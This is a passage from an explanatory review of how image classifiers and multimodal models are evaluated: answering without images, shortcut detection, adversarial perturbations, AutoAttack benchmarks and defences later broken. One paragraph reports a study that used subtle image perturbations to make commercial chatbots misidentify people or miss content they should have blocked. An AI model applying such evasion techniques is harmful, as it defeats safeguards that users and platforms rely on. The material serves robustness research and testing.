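The formula in *Mirage* does not correct for chance. This has the largest effect on yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks. A model that guesses at random without the picture, getting 50% right, and gets 80% right with it has a mirage score of 0.63, even though the text does not help it.

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The last column of this table is a recalculation that subtracts 25% for MMMU-Pro, which they describe as having four options per question, and 20% for the other two, which have five.

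| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
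| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The correction lowers the average of the nine scores from 0.63 to 0.47. Without images, every model still does far better than chance, so the main finding holds, but it is much weaker than a reader would expect from "70% to 80%".

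The table also conflicts with another claim in *Mirage*, that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. These figures may come from a separate run. The claim is also weak evidence on yes-or-no questions, because a model that scores 50% by guessing cannot gain more than 50 points.

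### Removing the questions that need no picture

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. The tester runs all the models without images, deletes every question that any of them answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images included. For the three models and three benchmarks in the table, this removed between 74% and 77% of the questions.

Many of those questions may have been sound, because B-Clean also deletes lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a benchmark whose questions gave nothing away. (Models that tend to make the same guesses would delete fewer.)

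The remaining questions are also biased against the models. Every model got each of them wrong from the text alone, so a model that ignored the picture and repeated its earlier answer would score zero, not 20%. This helps to explain why GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the rate for random guessing. ImageNet-A, built from one network's mistakes, has a similar bias. Asadi and colleagues accept that scores after B-Clean have no absolute meaning and can only be used to rank the models that took part in the cleaning.

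They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only in second and third place. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. After cleaning, the second and third models were 1.1 percentage points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 apart on MedXpertQA-MM, or about five and ten questions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### What a high score without images leaves open

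If a model can answer a benchmark's questions without the images, its score doesn't by itself show whether it uses them. The model that scores 45% without images and 60% with them answers 60 of every 100 questions correctly when it has the images. The text can account for at most 45 of those answers, so the images must have contributed to at least 15. They might have contributed to all 60, because a model that could guess an answer from the text may still use the image. Radiologists can also often guess a diagnosis from a patient's history, but that doesn't mean they ignore the X-ray.

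A simple model gives an estimate between these limits. Suppose the picture reveals the answer in a share s of the questions, and the model falls back on the text in the rest, where it is right with probability g. Its accuracy with images is then a = s + (1 − s)g, which gives

s = (a − g) / (1 − g)

For g = 0.45 and a = 0.60, s is 27%. On MicroVQA, s is 32% for GPT-5.1 and 54% for Gemini 3 Pro. The formula assumes that the picture helps equally often whether or not the text gives the answer away. If pictures help more on questions that are easy to guess, s is too low. Asadi and colleagues say that they do not claim models never use images.

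### Hiding or replacing a single object

Answers are much harder to guess from the wording in a balanced set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a photograph contains. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models on POPE, a benchmark of this kind, and on two others. Without images, all seven fell to near chance, as a sound classifier should.

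Partial damage affected the models' scores much less. A multimodal model converts a picture into image tokens, a few hundred or more lists of numbers that each start from one small patch. When Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the tokens at random, the accuracy of two models on POPE fell by only about three points. This is weak evidence against the models, since a quarter of a picture may be enough to find a chair. Lan and colleagues also point out that the tokens have already exchanged information before the deletion, so the remaining ones may describe the deleted patches.

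Removing the object is a stricter test. Lan and colleagues took photographs that contained the object and either blacked it out along its exact outline, blacked out a rectangle around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model classified the object as present.

| Model | Original photograph | Object black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
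|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

A black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove on a player's hand still suggests a glove, and a person might well answer yes when asked if there is one. Blacking out a rectangle around the glove removes the outline but leaves the player. The replacement test is the most convincing because it puts something else where the object was, and the models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. Some of these answers could be correct if the editing program missed a second example of the object.

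The strength of a model's preference for yes or no can also change without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues measured this preference as log p(yes) − log p(no), which is zero when both answers are equally likely. It was close to zero with no image and highest for the original photographs. Hiding or replacing the object lowered it, but it stayed above the no-image level. The models had therefore used the object, but the rest of the scene also supported a yes. Giving the models an "unknown" option made little difference in most cases. With no image, only InternVL3 ever chose it, for 11% of the questions.

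Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, searched the internal activity of three other open models for signs of mirages when a picture is present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same answer without the picture. For two of the models, they then trained a simple classifier on this activity to separate mirage-like answers from ones where the model had detected that the picture was missing. The third model hardly ever detected a missing picture, which left too few examples to compare. On matched pairs of answers, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier was right between 57% and 75% of the time in one set of tests. The label is only a proxy, because a model can use the picture and still reach the answer it would have given without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from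 an invented picture inside the model.

### Heat maps and their failures

To run a negative control, the tester must know what to remove. Researchers often look for candidates with heat maps, which colour each part of a picture by its estimated influence on the classifier's answer. One method covers small areas in turn and records how much the score drops. Others calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel. In a well-known case, heat maps showed that a classifier of horse photographs was relying on a copyright tag that appeared in many of its training pictures. Researchers call such a program a "Clever Hans" classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

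A heat map can mark something that hardly affects the results. In *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for COVID-19 Detection Using Chest X-Rays* (2020), a heat map marked words printed on an X-ray as evidence of COVID-19. But leaving such words in the test images changed the accuracy of the fully trained networks by at most 1.33%, and did not change the accuracy of the best ones. Copying letters from a healthy patient's X-ray onto a COVID-19 image lowered the predicted probability of COVID-19 only from 99.94% to 99.91%.

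Heat maps can also miss a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* warns that a map may highlight the correct part of the eye while the network uses the wrong feature within it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that maps can overlook a classifier's dependence on an object's size or position or on a picture's overall colour, and that they cannot highlight something absent from the picture.

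Bender and colleagues generate counterexamples. In one of their tests, they pasted a copyright tag onto photographs of faces and made it more visible when the person was smiling. A program then altered each photograph until the classifier changed its answer, and a reviewer checked whether the smile had changed. If only the tag had changed, the classifier was using the tag. The altered photograph went back into the training data with its correct label.

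Researchers can check a heat map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and measuring the loss of accuracy. In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) did this for a simulated classifier that works with light instead of a neural network. Its design lets each score be divided exactly among the parts of the encoded picture. Deleting the top 5% of pixels cut accuracy from 73% to 9% on 300 test pictures. A common map based on plain gradients, which measure sensitivity to each pixel, picked out pixels that mattered much less. The exact maps also exposed a dark frame around the pictures of one class, which Tongloy and Jomtarak then trimmed. They point out that even an exact division of the score doesn't prove what in the scene caused the answer.

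### Automated searches for shortcuts

Looking through thousands of heat maps is slow, and people may notice only the shortcuts they expect. Alavi (2026) automated the search in *Peel, Don't Whack*. His program compares pictures that a classifier gets wrong with ones it confidently gets right. A multimodal model describes both groups, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". The program then edits pictures to change the suspected shortcut and measures how much the classifier's score changes.

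Before running the test, Alavi chose the keywords that would count as naming the right shortcut. The program succeeded on four of five datasets under a lenient rule and two of five under a strict one, although most of the strict failures came from trivial differences such as plurals. These results come from a single run per dataset.

A more serious problem was false confirmation. The program originally accepted a hypothesis if the edit changed the classifier's score more than irrelevant pixel changes did. By that standard, it also accepted 10 of 30 placebos, which were edits such as swapping one background for another of the same type. Alavi then compared edits with placebos instead, which eliminated the false confirmations and kept the original discoveries. He made this change after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

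The generated edits were another weak point. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, ordinary training gave 74.1% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Retraining with exact background swaps raised this to 93.5%, but retraining with edits from an image generator raised it only to 80.0%. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check had changed the background. On a dataset of faces, the generated edits did not help.

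Shortcuts can also substitute for one another, as a zebra's stripes and outline can. Alavi built a dataset with eight shortcuts that each predicted the label, then changed them one at a time. In three of five runs, counting changed answers detected none of the eight, because each time the other seven still indicated the original label. Measuring the change in the classifier's score detected all eight.

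## Searching for the worst case

In most of the tests so far, a person chose how to change the pictures, such as by adding fog, smoothing a surface or covering an object. In a worst-case search, a program looks for the change that worsens the classifier's answer the most, within a set size limit. The changed picture often looks the same as the original to a person but gets a different label. This kind of change is called an adversarial perturbation.

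### The search as an optimisation problem

Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers, and y its correct label. The perturbation δ is another list of the same length, which the program adds to x. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the penalty L, also called the loss. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

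The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖ is a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value, so the program may change every value by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change in one place can fit within the budget if the rest are small. The L0 norm is the number of values that change. Researchers usually scale colour values to between 0 and 1, and a standard image file has 256 brightness levels, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels in either direction.

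Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a search that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the loss rises as each colour value rises. The method uses only the signs:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Each colour value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This would be the best possible perturbation if the loss were a linear function of the picture. For a neural network it is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

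x(t+1) = P[x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t), y))]

The projection P moves any value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that rises in each of the first four steps reaches the limit of its budget, and P cancels a fifth rise. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points, since it can get stuck at a picture that is worse than its close neighbours but not the worst one permitted.

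### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows how an invisible change can have a large effect. Suppose it takes a standard picture of 150,528 numbers, its weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and the program changes every input by one brightness level in the worst direction. The score then moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

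If the score is the log odds of one of two labels, log(p / (1 − p)), a drop of 5.9 in the score lowers p from 0.95 to 0.05.

Random changes of the same size have little effect on the score. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and each input moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. Changing every input in the worst direction moves the score almost 400 times as much. A classifier can therefore work well despite camera noise and still fail when someone searches for a perturbation. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear over short distances for small effects to accumulate in the same way.

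### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Testers cannot try every such change. Even if the budget is one brightness level, each of the image's 150,528 values can go down, stay the same or go up, so the number of possible pictures has more than 71,000 digits.

Testers run a search, or attack, on each image and count the images for which it finds no error. If the attack produces a wrong label within the perturbation budget, this proves that the classifier fails on that image. If it finds nothing, either no such error exists or the attack missed it. The share of images with no error found is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Another attack can lower this share but never raise it, and testing more images does not correct for a weak search.

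The gap between the measured and true figures can be very large. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports four attacks on a face-recognition network that correctly labelled 95.0% of ordinary photographs. Each attack was run on 1,024 images with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The network's accuracy was 88.8% under an attack that makes random changes without using the gradient, 16.9% under one that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and 0.9% under each of two forms of gradient search. The network labelled none of the images correctly under all four attacks. A developer who had tried only the random changes could have presented it as highly robust.

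### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Those four attacks make up AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), they describe it as "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent", and it has been tested on more than 50 models. Without fixed settings, developers testing their own defence could choose a weak attack, or run a strong one badly, and report the resulting high score.

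RobustBench, a public ranking of published models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Most of the leading models owe their robustness to adversarial training. In this method, developers generate perturbed images at each step and train the network on those instead of the originals (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022). The table shows results for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 models on the RobustBench lists.

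| Benchmark and L∞ budget | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest-scoring listed model | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The highest accuracies Bunzel found on unaltered pictures were 99.5% for CIFAR-10 and 91.0% for ImageNet, so the most robust models make considerably more mistakes on such pictures. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but the 30 robust ImageNet models were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary versions of the same designs. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, although a buyer would need it to judge whether the protection is worth the extra errors.

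The newest models in Bunzel's data date from 2024. The highest robust accuracy on the list is 62.12%, but some researchers have reported higher figures on ImageNet for much larger networks trained on web-scale image collections.

A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound, and other attacks have lowered the figure for some models in the ranking. A method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a search adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the method's score on RobustBench fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. The leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Another CIFAR-10 model's score fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

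An adaptive attack is a search designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. RobustBench's organisers welcome such attacks but do not require them, arguing that they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. Instead, they accept only the kinds of model for which they think a standard attack, AutoAttack, gives a reliable estimate of robustness. AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable minimum test for familiar kinds of network, but a weaker test for unusual defences.

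Perfect robust accuracy may not be a sensible target. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model, then showed people the perturbed pictures it had misclassified. From this small study, they estimate that people's accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the perturbed pictures no longer fit their original labels. If so, some of the model's answers are defensible among the 26% of pictures it gets wrong. Their projections for larger networks also level off at about 90%, and they consider it impractical to reach that level by adding size and data alone.

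### Changes outside the budget

A robust accuracy figure applies to one norm and one budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with adversarial training had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A claim that a classifier is robust is therefore incomplete unless it states the budget.

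Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) computed perturbations with the one-step gradient method and transformed them slightly before adding them to the pictures. Models that had done well against both AutoAttack and the ordinary one-step method were vulnerable to the transformed perturbations. Amerehi and Healy conclude that current defences may generalise poorly beyond the changes their developers assumed, and that narrow tests can inflate robustness scores. If the transformed perturbations stay within the original budget, AutoAttack missed errors it should have found. Otherwise, the original scores may be sound but cover too few kinds of change.

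Training a network against one kind of perturbation can also give it some protection against others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports that small changes to the design and training scheme of networks trained against L∞ perturbations made them more robust to those perturbations. The gains were even larger for kinds of perturbation not used in training. A developer can't assume that protection will carry over or that it won't, so a claim of general robustness requires tests with perturbations not used in training.

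### Printed pictures and solid objects

Photographing an image can change its angle and lighting and add noise, any of which might disrupt a perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed perturbed pictures and photographed them with a phone, and a classifier still mislabelled many of the photographs.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, extended the search to solid objects. Instead of raising the loss for one picture, they optimised a surface pattern for its average effect over many simulated views:

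maximise the average of L(T(x + δ), y) over random transformations T

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a search for patterns that make a classifier mislabel an object despite changes in rotation, distance and lighting. The paper tested one such pattern on a 3D-printed toy turtle, photographed from various angles. A standard ImageNet network labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in only two. The pattern was visible, but people still saw a turtle.

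In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in about 85% of the video frames they tested. The classifier was a small network they had trained themselves, not a complete driving system, which could also use maps, other sensors and several frames in a row. The result shows that such failures can happen in real viewing conditions, but not how often a car on the market would miss a stop sign.

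Like tests with pasted backgrounds, physical tests need a control. The tester prints an unaltered copy and photographs it in the same way as the altered one.

### Which claims a perturbation refutes

Suppose a company reports that its classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs from a certain group of farms. This average-case claim describes how often the program errs on pictures that nobody has designed to fool it, so it can be true even if adversarial perturbations exist. Ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to push thousands of pixels in the worst direction at once, and nobody gains by making a cow harder to recognise. A robust network might even be worse for the company if it makes more errors on ordinary pictures.

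Someone who submits a picture to a content filter or a face-recognition gate may want to deceive it, and can choose the picture. A claim about security therefore depends on whether anyone can find a failure, however rare failures are among ordinary pictures. A robust accuracy of 74% does not mean that an attacker would fail 74% of the time, since someone who can choose among several pictures needs only one that works. An attacker can also ignore the test's limit on how much a picture can be changed. A sticker or a strange camera angle may be enough, and critics have long argued that such simple methods make invisible perturbations of little practical importance.

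Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, argue that invisible changes to a picture matter when people rely on a multimodal model to tell them about a picture they can also see. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine assumes that it has processed the same scene they see. Zhang and colleagues made subtle changes to pictures and tested commercial models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. The models answered confidently about something other than what people would see. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or overlook content they should have blocked, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

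The researchers used only long-established techniques and did not need access to the commercial models' internals. They regard their success rates as lower bounds, since a determined attacker could test variants in advance. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this problem, because the model may be correctly applying its rules to a picture it has misread. The rates apply to the versions tested and to deliberately altered pictures, so they do not estimate how often these models misread ordinary photographs.

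### What the networks respond to

A third kind of claim is that a classifier perceives pictures as people do. A perturbation that changes a network's label but not a person's is evidence against this claim. It doesn't show what the network is responding to, and the distinction between performance and competence applies here too.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that perturbations exploit patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. To test this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 training pictures until a network assigned each one a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the pictures to match. A picture that people would still see as a dog might now be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on these pictures, and it correctly classified about 63% of ordinary test pictures, compared with the 10% expected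 from guessing.

The network could not have learned this from the visible objects, because the new labels were unrelated to them. In a harder version, every picture in a class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible objects would misclassify ordinary pictures. The new network still classified about 44% of ordinary pictures correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify unaltered photographs.

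This explanation does not cover every perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the perturbed pictures learned nothing useful about ordinary ones. Perturbations thus seem to exploit predictive patterns in some cases and peculiarities of a single network in others. The results of Ilyas and colleagues matter more for capability claims, because they show that part of a network's genuine test score can come from patterns that no person would mention when explaining what a cat looks like. Those patterns resemble the shortcuts in the farm photographs, except that they may hold across a much wider range of pictures.

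### Can people anticipate a network's mistakes?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned how alien the networks' answers are. They showed people strange pictures, told them that a machine had labelled each one, and asked them to guess the label. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and one drawn at random from the other pictures, they picked the network's about three times in four. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people have some insight into what leads a network to its answer.

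In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker and more variable agreement, which depended on the experimenter's choice of pictures and alternative labels. A round yellow pattern may look more like a bagel than like a randomly chosen alternative, such as a chainlink fence, without looking much like a bagel. Agreement fell when the alternatives were more plausible, and there was none for pictures made by some well-known methods.

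Another limitation is that the task measures how well people can guess a machine's answer, not whether they see what it reports. Fooling images contain no recognisable object, so success with them is weak evidence about how people would respond to a perturbed photograph of a dog, in which they simply see the dog. Zhou and Firestone's results are good evidence that some machine errors follow visible cues, but not that people and networks generally see the same things.

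### Robust networks and human judgement

Adversarial training might make networks more human-like, since it makes them ignore many changes that people don't notice. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, a program searched for pictures that the two labelled differently, such as one as "lion" and the other as "race car". The search adjusted the inputs to an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the pictures contained object-like forms. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

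The classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants matched them between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The two classifiers in a pair always disagreed, so every human answer agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over all four had to be about 50% whatever people saw. The individual scores are more informative than the average, since no classifier did much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated choices that followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

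Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap may still overstate the difference on ordinary photographs, because the search had selected pictures that were difficult for similar networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, although a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate relationship.

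A broader survey by Hoak, Li and McDaniel supports this conclusion. It compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks, including measures of how closely the models match human behaviour and brain activity, and found only a weak overall correlation between average alignment and robustness under AutoAttack. A developer who claims that a model has human-like perception therefore needs to compare it directly with people, because a good robustness score is a poor substitute.

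## Robustness claims that later tests overturned, and claims backed by proof

Developers of defences for image classifiers have repeatedly taken their failure to find errors as evidence of robustness, and stronger searches have then found errors. Carlini (2024) reports in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that he has broken more than 30 published defences.

### Ten detectors

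Some developers tried to detect and reject perturbed pictures instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their attackers ranged from one who doesn't know that there is a detector to one who knows exactly how it works and searches for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector.

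Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had expected, even against the weakest attacker. One, a second network that reads the classifier's internal activity, caught 99% of the pictures made with simple attacks such as the one-step gradient method. Against a stronger standard attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and raised a false alarm on 28% of ordinary pictures. Against the strongest attacker, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacks got past every detector with changes too small for people to see.

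One detector looked for perturbed digits by measuring patterns that hardly vary among ordinary digits and were much stronger in perturbed ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the MNIST images, where the perturbations had changed pixels that are nearly always zero in ordinary digits. CIFAR-10 pictures have no empty border, and the method could not tell perturbed ones from ordinary ones.

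The most resilient detector runs each picture through the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejects the picture if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the pictures perturbed by Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the detector worked. Instead, they worked out that their search could not optimise the formula they had given it, wrote a different one and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes about five times as large as those needed to fool an unprotected network, but they were still invisible.

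They had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because the developers had not released their code, so some details may differ from the originals.

### Why the first tests passed

A gradient search can fail to find errors in a classifier that makes many of them. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a score 2 points higher than the other. The usual loss, −log p, rises at a rate of 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, as this lead shrinks, which is enough to guide a search. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which is higher for any picture, so the classifier returns the same labels and makes the same errors. But the lead is now 200, and the rate is 1/(1 + e²⁰⁰), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the search has no direction to follow and never leaves the original picture, and the developer would measure a large but false gain in robustness.

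Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

Two techniques deal with most cases. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the colour values, the tester runs that step as usual but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If a defence changes the picture at random, each gradient is partly noise, so the tester averages the gradients from many random draws. Averaging 100 independent draws cuts the noise to about a tenth. The search for the 3D-printed turtle's pattern, which had to fool a classifier from many angles, used the same kind of averaging.

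### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences to see whether those tests were good enough. They broke all thirteen, at least in part. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected a speech-recognition system. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 except where noted.

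| Defence | Robust accuracy in the original tests | Robust accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest signals in each layer (with adversarial training) | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Combine networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
| Combine networks trained to disagree (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blend the picture with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Delete random pixels and reconstruct them (with adversarial training) | 50% | 32% |
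| Check the label with adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Use such detectors as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

The first defence in the table masks gradients on purpose. Tiny changes to a picture alter which signals are strongest, so the loss jumps from one level to another and the gradient at any single point is useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around each picture from 20,000 random perturbations, and their attack left the classifier with almost no correct answers.

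Other tests failed for simpler reasons. The original test of the networks trained to disagree used only ten search steps, each a tenth of the largest allowed change, so a colour value that moved the wrong way even once could not reach the limit. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps brought it down to 10%, and three repetitions from different starting points to 7%. A different kind of search, repeated a few times, found an error for every remaining picture. For the adversarially trained detectors, the original attack used part of the allowed change to raise the scores of several detectors when it needed to fool only one.

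Some of the defences did nothing useful or made things worse. The network that blends pictures scored 43.9% with the blending and 42.5% without it. An adversarially trained network that deletes and reconstructs pixels scored 32%, while the same design scores over 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because the attack used in training was too weak to produce the worst pictures.

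All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but this doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas and left out any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They reported every defence they had selected, whatever the outcome, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed that the new results were accurate.

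### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", whose robustness claim was convincing but mistaken. The defence makes copies of a picture at several resolutions, adds random noise and passes them all to one network. It takes a separate set of class scores from several of the network's layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is zero. The final score for a class is its third-highest value across the layers, so misleading scores from one or two layers should not be enough to decide the label.

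Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their defence with AutoAttack and reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, without adversarial training. The results were high but not implausible. They also had evidence that the gradients were useful. When they started from a blank picture and searched for a change of any size that would produce the label "cat", features of a cat appeared. Earlier researchers had observed this in networks that really were robust.

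In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' code and tried increasingly strong searches, each building on the last.

| Search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
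| Search on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A second attack fooled the defence on a few more pictures, and together the two attacks cut its accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, removing CrossMax during the search strengthened the attack more than any other single change. Pictures that fooled the defence without CrossMax usually fooled the full defence too, so CrossMax had been making errors harder to find rather than preventing them. A plot of the loss around one picture showed tall spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the random noise constant.

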